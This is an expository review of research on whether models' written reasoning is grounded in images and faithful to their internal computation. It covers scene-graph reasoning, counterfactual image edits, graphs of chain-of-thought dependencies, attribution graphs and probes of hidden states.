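*Scene Graph Thinking* (Yang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a vision-language model to write parts of a scene graph into its reasoning. Each time the model mentions an object, it also gives the object's position and estimated depth. When asked whether a jar is to the left or right of a pitcher, it wrote that the jar spans horizontal positions 564 to 671 and the pitcher 770 to 908, so the jar is on the left.

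A reader can check those numbers, but the model may not need to write them. On V*, a set of questions about small details in large images, nearly half of a 3-billion-parameter model's gain came from training on the answers alone. The model scored 75.4 per cent before training, 79.1 after training on the answers, and 83.2 when it was also trained to write the objects, positions and depths.

Yang and colleagues then used reinforcement learning, first rewarding only correct answers in the right format, which gave an accuracy of 85.9 per cent. They then tried a position reward, which checks that each named object is at the stated position, and a relevance reward, which checks that the object is relevant to the question. Adding the position reward alone lowered accuracy to 85.0 per cent, adding the relevance reward alone raised it to 87.1, and adding both raised it to 89.0. Yang and colleagues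 suggest that, with the position reward alone, the model named conspicuous objects unrelated to the question, so its steps could be correctly grounded without helping to answer it. *SpatialThinker* (2025) also combines reinforcement learning with scene graphs limited to what the question needs.

### Marking each description as true or false

*Journey Before Destination* (Uppaal, Htut and colleagues, 2025) measures grounding one sentence at a time. A judge model, Claude 4 Sonnet, describes the image, then labels each sentence of the reasoning as perception if it describes the image, or as reasoning if it draws a conclusion. It also marks each perception sentence as true or false. In one example, a model states that solution A has five particles and solution B has four, then concludes that A has more. The sentences giving the counts are perception, and the conclusion is reasoning.

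The main score is simple:

false perception rate = false perception sentences / all perception sentences

Two of the researchers labelled 300 chains by hand to check the judge. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their agreement with the judge was 0.93 for the number of perception sentences and 0.69 for the number of false ones. On science questions, the second figure was 0.56, below the 0.6 that Uppaal and colleagues consider acceptable. These figures compare counts for each chain, so the judge and a person could both find one false sentence in a chain but pick different sentences.

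They also tried correcting the false sentences. A second model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, finds the first false description, and the original model rewrites it up to three times before continuing. The results for a model called ThinkLite-VL, in per cent, were:

| | False perception, before | False perception, after | Correct answers, before | Correct answers, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMEvalPro | 13.4 | 4.8 | 78.7 | 82.8 |
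| HallusionBench | 22.0 | 7.9 | 55.3 | 64.3 |
| MMVP | 8.4 | 1.7 | 35.0 | 39.7 |

Uppaal and colleagues give examples of correct answers that follow false descriptions and of a wrong answer that follows true descriptions, and report that accuracy is only weakly related to grounding. The rates in the table combine right and wrong answers, so they don't show what share of correct answers follow a false description. They suggest, however, that many wrong answers follow true descriptions. The hand-labelled chains had just over three perception sentences each. If MMVP chains have a similar number, at most 28 per cent of them contain a false description, but 65 per cent of the answers were wrong.

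The improvement in accuracy does not necessarily show that answers depend on the descriptions, because the correction also signals a mistake and gives the model another chance to examine the image. When a different model found the errors, the false perception rate on MMVP fell almost as far, to 2.1 per cent, but accuracy dropped from 35.0 to 32.0. The fall in false perception may also be overstated, because two versions of Claude found the errors and judged the result.

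The false perception rate measures only grounding. A correct answer after a false description suggests that the answer did not depend on that description, but testing this requires an intervention.

### Changing the picture so that the answer changes

*VisualFLIP* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models on 687 pairs of images. The same question is asked about both images in a pair, but the correct answers differ because a small edit changes the fact that decides the answer. For edits to existing images, a model first lists the objects and their properties, such as a weight of 8 kg on the left tray of a balance. The researchers correct this list where necessary and use it to plan the edit, for example changing the weight to 4 kg. The tested models see only the images, not the list.

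A model that gives the same answer to both images must be wrong at least once. The "collapse rate" measures how often this happens when the model can answer at least one of the two:

collapse rate = pairs with one right answer and the same answer twice / pairs with at least one right answer

| | Both images right (%) | Collapse rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 9.2 | 53.0 |
| GPT-4o | 23.3 | 50.6 |
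| Kimi K2.6 | 41.6 | 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 57.2 | 13.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.6 | 5.8 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 81.2 | 7.3 |

The older models often kept their answer when the evidence changed, while the newer ones usually updated it. The updated answer wasn't necessarily right, though. Kimi K2.6 almost always changed its answer but got both images right less than half the time.

Models can also change their answers when only irrelevant parts of the image change. After edits of similar size to those parts, Qwen3.6-Plus changed its answer in 2 per cent of cases and GPT-5-mini in 40 per cent. Earlier answers also had an effect. Qwen3.6-Plus collapsed on 6.8 per cent of pairs when given the images separately, but repeated its first answer in 39.2 per cent of cases when given the second image in the same conversation. The two rates have slightly different denominators.

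These results are good evidence that the newer models' answers depend on the relevant part of the picture. They don't show that the answers depend on the written reasoning, because the test doesn't examine that reasoning and the models had to answer before giving any explanation.

### Changing the reasoning and keeping the picture

Liu, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Faithfulness of Visual Thinking*, studied models that zoom in on parts of an image as they reason. The enlarged crops appear in the reasoning as evidence. The researchers replaced each crop with one from the wrong place, or left the crops alone and put mistakes into the text. The accuracy on V* changed by these percentage points:

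| | Wrong crops | Mistakes in the text |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEyes | −1.05 | −13.09 |
| Pixel-Reasoner | −1.64 | −8.20 |
| Model trained with a new reward | −3.66 | −17.80 |

The effect of the wrong crops on the first two models could be due to chance, so these models' own crops were mostly unnecessary, even though a reader would naturally take them for the evidence. The models could have found the object in the full image, which they still had. Liu and colleagues trained the third model with a reward for small crops from which another model could answer correctly. Its crops had a statistically significant effect on V*, but their average effect on two sets of higher-resolution images was not significant.

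In *Analyzing Reasoning Consistency in Large Multimodal Models under Cross-Modal Conflicts*, Zhu, Liang and colleagues (2026) edited a graph of the reasoning itself, much as Somov and colleagues edited checklists. They used 100 questions about short videos. GPT-4o turned each step of a correct chain of thought into a small graph of objects, attributes and relations, then proposed false replacements for one element. The researchers chose the replacement to which the tested model assigned the highest probability. For instance, "a person picked up a cup" might become "a person picked up a book". The tested model then received the video and the edited chain, and continued the reasoning.

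In five models with 7 or 8 billion weights, 50 to 93 per cent of the continuations adopted the error, depending on the model and the edit. Most of the others contained correct reasoning but did not mention the error. At most 7 per cent included a statement that the text contradicted the video.

The answers did not always follow the reasoning. When the false element was an object in the third step, LongVILA adopted it in 85 per cent of cases but still answered 71 per cent of the questions correctly. These figures suggest that at least 56 per cent of its answers were correct despite reasoning that accepted the error. The true figure may be lower, because each model had three attempts and the accuracy score may count a question as correct if any attempt succeeded. Some of the false objects may also have been irrelevant to the answer, because these edits were not designed to change it, unlike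 those in *VisualFLIP*.

Zhu, Liang and colleagues let the models look again at particular video frames and added a summary of the corrected facts to the reasoning. For false objects in the first step, these changes raised Qwen2.5-VL's rate of explicit corrections from 0 to 31 per cent and its accuracy from 28 to 36 per cent.

A model can also identify a change correctly and then contradict itself later in its reasoning. In an example from *ReactBench* (2026), a model's early steps noted an altered attribute in an edited image, but its later steps argued for the usual one. A judge that checked each sentence separately would mark the early steps as true, even though the conclusion contradicted them.

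*Step-Level Visual Grounding Faithfulness Predicts Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Long-Horizon Vision-Language Models* (Rahman et al., 2026) therefore combines grounding checks with controlled changes to the visual evidence, and argues that neither is enough alone. An evaluator could edit the motorcycle photograph so that the man is riding. Both the answer and the step about his position should then change. If the answer became "riding" while the chain still described him as crouching on the ground, the model would have used the picture in a way that the chain doesn't show.

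## Graphs recovered from written reasoning and from internal activations

A chain of thought is written as a list of sentences, but its argument is rarely linear because a step may combine two earlier results or check something from much further back. After the model has answered, researchers can recover a graph of these connections from the text or from the network's internal activity. A graph made from the text shows the structure of the written argument, while one made from internal activity is a hypothesis about how the model produced its next word. Researchers can test that hypothesis by changing the activity.

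### Marking which steps use which

Banfi, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Failures in LLM Reasoning by Learning Structured Representations of Chain-of-Thought*, made graphs of the long chains of thought that three openly available reasoning models wrote. Their method has four stages:

1. A program splits the text at words such as "therefore" and "however", and joins up fragments shorter than 100 characters.
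2. A second language model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, considers every pair of steps. It decides whether the later one follows from the earlier one, uses it as background, comments on it, repeats it or has nothing to do with it. It also rates the strength of the connection from 0 to 10.
3. A program merges steps that repeat each other.
4. A graph neural network receives the graph without any of the text and predicts whether the final answer is correct.

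In a simple invented case, the graph might look like this:

```
Step 1: 120 km in 2 hours is 60 km/h. ---+

+--> Step 3: The second leg takes 1.5 hours.
Step 2: The second leg is 90 km. --------+
```

On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, these graphs predicted correctness better than the length of the text did. They also did slightly better than an earlier method that arranges the steps in a tree, where a step can't have two parents. The percentages of correct predictions were:

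| Model that wrote the reasoning | From length | From a tree | From a graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 65.9 | 68.2 | 70.5 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 57.6 | 62.9 | 65.4 |
| MiMo-7B-RL | 61.4 | 63.0 | 64.8 |

The predictions also helped to choose between attempts. The smaller DeepSeek model answered 600 questions from another set five times each. A typical attempt was right 43.2 per cent of the time, compared with 54.5 per cent for the attempt whose graph looked most promising.

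Individual mistakes were very hard to detect from the graphs. A similar network recognised 67 per cent of the redundant steps but only 8 per cent of the steps that contained an error, such as a wrong calculation. This makes sense because a wrong calculation can have the same place in an argument as a right one. If step 1 wrongly gave the speed as 50 km/h, the arrows in the graph would not change.

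Banfi and colleagues also found that early planning steps mattered most to the graph network's predictions when it correctly predicted success. When it correctly predicted failure, steps in the middle mattered most, especially those that combined many earlier ones. They point out that these findings explain the graph network, not the language model that wrote the reasoning.

The arrows have the same limitation. Llama infers them from the text alone, and would draw the same ones if a person had copied out the text. The arrow from step 1 to step 3 means that step 3 makes sense as a consequence of step 1. But the model that wrote step 3 also had the question in its input, and may have worked out the 1.5 hours directly from that. Changing the speed in step 1 to 50 km/h, an edit like those of Somov and colleagues, would show whether step 3 changes with it. Matching written steps to Freebase triples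 also doesn't show how the model produced those steps.

### Merging five attempts into one graph

Ling, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Correct Prediction, Wrong Steps?*, use graphs of this kind to improve the reasoning itself. Their system, CRAFT, has a model answer the same question five times, on the assumption that correct steps recur while mistakes vary. It drops steps whose wording is unusual compared with the other attempts. The model then turns each attempt into a graph and rates its confidence in each edge, and a program merges the five graphs:

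weight in one attempt = 0.7 × model's confidence + 0.3 × overlap in wording between the two steps

weight in the merged graph = sum of the weights in the attempts / 5

The program deletes edges with a merged weight below 0.3. If an edge has a weight of 0.9 in two attempts and is missing from the other three, its merged weight is 1.8 / 5 = 0.36, and the program keeps it. If the edge appears in only one attempt, its merged weight is 0.18, and the program deletes it. The model then writes a new solution by going through the merged graph in order, one node at a time.

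These are the percentages of correct answers with GPT-5.4-nano, on two sets of logic questions and two of competition mathematics:

| | One chain of thought | Majority vote | CRAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLD (logic) | 77.0 | 78.6 | 83.0 |
| ProofWriter (logic) | 84.6 | 87.0 | 96.2 |
| Omni-MATH | 33.7 | 48.8 | 55.5 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.1 | 57.6 | 63.2 |

Agreement between attempts explains only part of the gain. In a separate set of runs, using one attempt instead of five lowered the score by 6.1 points on Omni-MATH but slightly raised it on ProofWriter. Removing the graph lowered scores by 3.4 to 9.5 points with this model, and on three of the four datasets the drop was larger than from using a single attempt. Rewriting a solution step by step along a graph apparently helps even when there is no other attempt to compare it with.

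CRAFT builds a graph describing earlier texts, then uses it as input for a new one. The graph can therefore influence the new answer, though the model may not use it, as with any graph in a prompt. It doesn't explain any of the five original answers, because it combines steps from several attempts and leaves out whatever was unique to one. Ling and colleagues also acknowledge that consensus doesn't guarantee correctness. If most attempts share a mistake, merging them reinforces it.

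To check the extraction of edges, the researchers wrote out 500 known proofs as numbered steps and had three models mark the dependencies between steps. The models recovered most of the graphs perfectly, which is good evidence that a language model can identify the dependencies in a clearly written proof. A model's own reasoning is messier, and even a perfectly extracted graph would describe the written text rather than the model's internal computation.

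### How an attribution graph is made

To study a model's computation, researchers have to work with the numbers inside the network. Its individual units, called neurons, are hard to interpret because each one responds to many unrelated things. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a second network to imitate part of the model using far more units, called features, only a few of which are active at once. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model released in October 2024, they trained 30 million features, of which about 235 are active for a typical word or word fragment. Many features have a recognisable meaning, which people find by looking at the texts that activate them. They might label one feature "Texas" and another "say a capital".

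An attribution graph describes how the model arrived at one particular word. Its nodes are the words of the prompt, the active features and the possible outputs. The edges are numbers:

edge from A to B = activation of A × weight from A to B

input to B = sum of all the edges into B

Suppose a "say Austin" feature becomes active when its input is above 1.0. With invented numbers, the edges might be:

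| From | Activation | Weight | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Say a capital | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Dallas | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

The total is 1.5, so the feature is active. Without the edge from "Texas", the total would be 0.7 and the feature would be inactive.

This simple addition is possible only because the method holds part of the model fixed. The features replace the layers that process each word separately. The attention layers, which move information between words, keep the attention weights they had on that prompt. The features don't fully reproduce the layers they replace. In a smaller test model, a version running entirely on features chose the same next word as the original about half the time, counting only words that the original predicted correctly but without great confidence. Ameisen and colleagues therefore add "error nodes", which supply what the features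 miss and have no interpretation.

A complete graph can have millions of edges. A program removes the edges that contribute least to the output, which typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and reduces the share of behaviour the graph explains by a fifth. Researchers then group related features by hand to make a diagram people can follow.

### From Dallas to Austin

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it continued with "Austin". It could have worked out the state first, or simply memorised the answer from similar sentences. The attribution graph contains both routes:

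```
Dallas  --> Texas ---------+
                           +--> say "Austin" --> Austin
capital --> say a capital -+

Dallas  ---------------------------------------> Austin   (shortcut)
```

A graph built from an imitation of the model might not describe the model itself, so Lindsey and colleagues tested the graph by intervening on the original model. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features, and the model named other state capitals. Suppressing the "say a capital" features made the model continue with something other than a capital.

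Next they replaced the middle step. They ran the same prompt with Oakland in place of Dallas to find the features that stood for California. Then they returned to the Dallas prompt, suppressed the "Texas" features and switched on the "California" ones. The model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence that the model looks up a capital using whatever state is represented at that point. If it had only memorised a link from Dallas to Austin, changing the state should not have produced the capital of California.

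The experiment doesn't measure how much the shortcut normally contributes. Lindsey and colleagues suppressed features by pushing them to a negative multiple of their usual value, a stronger change than switching them off. A swap this strong can override the shortcut even if the shortcut alone would have produced "Austin". Setting the "Texas" features to zero and leaving "Dallas" unchanged would better test whether the middle step was necessary.

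A knowledge graph would explain the same answer with two triples:

```
Dallas --located in--> Texas --capital--> Austin
```

The two explanations look alike but describe different things. The triples state facts about geography, which are true regardless of which model answers or how. The attribution graph describes one model on one prompt. Its "capital" node pushes the model towards a type of answer, rather than representing a relation between two places. The graph also includes the shortcut, which the triples leave out because it isn't a fact about Texas. And it can be faithful even when the answer is wrong. After the swap, a graph running through California to Sacramento would correctly describe what the model did, even though a knowledge graph would contain no such path from Dallas.

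### A quarter of the prompts

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The examples they published are successes, and they say even these capture only a small fraction of what the model was doing.

The fixed attention weights cause some of the failures. One prompt asked in what year the Second World War ended and offered 1776, 1945 and 1865 as options A, B and C. The model answered "B". The graph attributes this answer to a feature associated with correct options that was active near the letter B. It does not show how the model identified 1945 as correct, because the choice depended on attention weights, which the graph does not explain. A few months later, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to explain attention weights through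 features and add them to the graph.

The standard graph also omits inactive features, even when their inactivity helps explain the output. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, some features that promote "I can't answer" are on by default, and familiar names switch them off. To explain why the model invents an answer, a researcher needs to know what suppressed these features, but the graph doesn't show them. Error nodes can also dominate part of a graph. When a request for harmful software was disguised with scrambled capitals, almost every node on the scrambled words was an error node, so researchers could not trace why the model refused.

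Ameisen and colleagues also compared the graphs with the effects of interventions across many features. One feature's influence on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 (1 would be a perfect match) with the effect of switching off the first feature in the real model. Predictions were reasonably accurate one layer after a change and much worse many layers later. They conclude that the graphs may be right at a coarse level, but that the details have a lot of room for improvement.

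### Recognising a wrong step from its graph

Drawing and reading these graphs by hand is slow, so Zhao, Koishekenov and colleagues (2026) automated the reading in *Verifying Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Its Computational Graph*. They replaced layers of Llama 3.1 (8 billion weights) with features, made an attribution graph for every step of its written reasoning, and summarised each graph in a list of statistics, including the number of active features, the strength of their activity, the density of their connections, and the model's confidence in its output. They then trained a classifier on these statistics to tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

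The table below gives the chance, in per cent, that the classifier rates a random incorrect step as more suspicious than a random correct one. Guessing would score 50. The last column instead gives the share of correct steps the classifier would flag if set to catch 95 per cent of the errors.

| | Best other method | Attribution graphs | Correct steps flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| True-or-false expressions | 58.8 | 75.9 | 79.2 |
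| Arithmetic | 76.5 | 92.5 | 37.1 |
| School mathematics problems (GSM8K) | 62.6 | 70.2 | 79.6 |

The graphs contain information about errors that the other methods miss, but outside pure arithmetic, a user would have to recheck most of the correct steps to catch nearly every error. The patterns also differ between tasks. A classifier trained on arithmetic scored 57.0 on GSM8K, and one trained on true-or-false expressions scored 44.4, which is worse than guessing. Training on all three tasks together restored most of the accuracy.

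The shape of the graph contributed less than its individual features. On arithmetic, leaving out the statistics about connections lowered the score from 92.5 to 90.9, while leaving out those about individual features lowered it to 88.3. The classifier may rely mostly on unusual activity and much less on the route the information took.

In one case, Zhao and colleagues used the classifier to help trace an error to a cause. Asked to evaluate 7 × ((5 + 9) + 7), the model correctly added 5 and 9, then multiplied 14 by 7 instead of first adding 7. The classifier flagged this step, and the graph contained a very active feature associated with multiplication. When the researchers set that feature to zero, the model wrote 14 + 7 = 21 and reached the correct answer, 147.

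The feature was in the last layer, just before the output, so suppressing it may have done little more than stop the model from writing "Multiply". The feature would still be a cause of the error, but whatever activated it too early is the more interesting cause. Zhao and colleagues corrected another error by strengthening a feature that was too weak, and describe these interventions as a proof of concept.

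### Wrong answers from the right documents

A model can also fail when retrieval has supplied the information it needs. In *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails*, Guo, Lin and colleagues (2026) compared attribution graphs for 500 correct and 500 incorrect answers from Llama 3 (8 billion weights) on each of three question sets. The graphs' nodes are words at each layer rather than features, so the edges show how information moved from the question and the documents to the answer.

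Graphs of correct answers had longer paths and more connections, and influence was spread over more words than in graphs of incorrect answers, where a few words dominated. A detector trained on the graphs was on average 11.5 per cent more accurate at spotting wrong answers than the model was when asked to judge its own answers. But harder questions probably produce more wrong answers, so question difficulty could partly explain the difference between the graphs.

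Guo and colleagues then used 667 questions whose documents mixed useful and misleading passages. When the model answered correctly, more of the influence stayed among the words of the question in the early layers, whereas more went straight from the question to answer words taken from the documents when it was wrong. To correct this, they adjusted the attention weights while the model ran. In the early layers, they multiplied attention between question words by 1.5 and halved attention to the documents. In later layers, they strengthened the connection between the question and the answer being generated. Accuracy rose from 56.5 to 61.6 per cent, a net gain of about 34 questions. They had found the pattern in the same 667 questions, so the gain might be smaller on new ones.

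One question was which character in the film *Country Strong* is played by the singer who sang "May We All" with Florida Georgia Line. Before the change, the model stopped after identifying the singer, Tim McGraw. Afterwards, it also identified the character, James Canter.

Guo and colleagues describe the improved answers as more faithful, but they measured correctness. Halving the attention to the documents could also make the model rely more on its parametric knowledge. In another of their examples, the model first replied that the documents didn't give the date Allied troops landed in the region bordering the Sahel. After the change, it identified the region as North Africa and gave the right date. It may have combined the passages better or drawn on its parametric knowledge, and a removal test could help determine which.

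### Reading a proof graph from hidden states

Probing starts from the other end, with a graph the researcher already has. Zhong, He and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Think with DAGs*, looked for the known proofs of ProofWriter questions inside language models. (A DAG, or directed acyclic graph, is one whose arrows never lead back to where they started.) They gave a model the facts and rules followed by one statement from the proof, and averaged the vectors that the network computed for the words of that statement. These vectors are called hidden states. A very simple program, the probe, then predicted the statement's place in the proof:

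predicted depth = w₁z₁ + w₂z₂ + w₃z₃ + …

Here the z's are the numbers in the averaged vector, and the w's are weights learned in training. Two similar probes each take a pair of statements. One predicts how many steps apart the statements are, and the other predicts whether an edge joins them. A separate program assembles a graph from the three probes' predictions.

In Qwen3-14B, the probes worked best around layer 25, well before the output. There they did much better than probes given the statement without the facts and rules, or given only word counts. In one example, the graph reconstructed from layer 22 had five of the proof's six edges and few false ones. The graph became clearer as the model wrote out its reasoning, but mainly in attempts that ended with a correct answer.

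This shows that the hidden states contain information about the proof. It doesn't show that the model uses it. Suppose a hidden state consists of just two numbers, and the next layer computes:

score for "true" = 3 × z₁ + 0 × z₂

If z₂ records a statement's depth exactly, a probe will predict the depth perfectly. But changing z₂ cannot change the answer, because the next layer multiplies it by zero. In a real network, such information may be left over from processing the text, or may serve another purpose, such as choosing the next sentence of the explanation. The model could represent the whole proof and still answer by the kind of shortcut that Creswell and Shanahan suspected.

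Zhong and colleagues therefore tried changing the hidden states. They let Qwen3-4B write the first 384 tokens of its reasoning, found the places where it mentioned statements from the proof, and shifted the hidden states there very slightly, so that the probes' predictions moved closer to the correct graph. The model then continued writing. In some runs they repeated this once or twice later on. They used 121 questions that the model had originally answered wrongly and 121 that it had answered correctly, with three runs of each. The numbers of correct answers, out of 363, were:

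| | Originally wrong | Originally right |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 47 | 332 |
| Changed once | 63 | 331 |
| Changed twice | 71 | 336 |
| Changed three times | 73 | 334 |

Running the model again without the shifts corrected 47 answers, because its output is partly random. The shifts corrected up to 26 more and did almost no harm elsewhere, so they affected the model's reasoning. Zhong and colleagues conclude that the structure is readable and also matters to the model's behaviour.

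But they calculated each shift from the correct proof, which the model didn't have. The shift may have helped by giving the model information about the solution, which wouldn't show that the model normally relies on the structure the probes found. Shifts of the same size in random directions would show whether any small disturbance helps. A more demanding test would push the hidden states towards a specific wrong proof while the model is on course for a correct answer. If the model then gave the answer that the wrong proof implies, its answer would depend on the graph the probes read.
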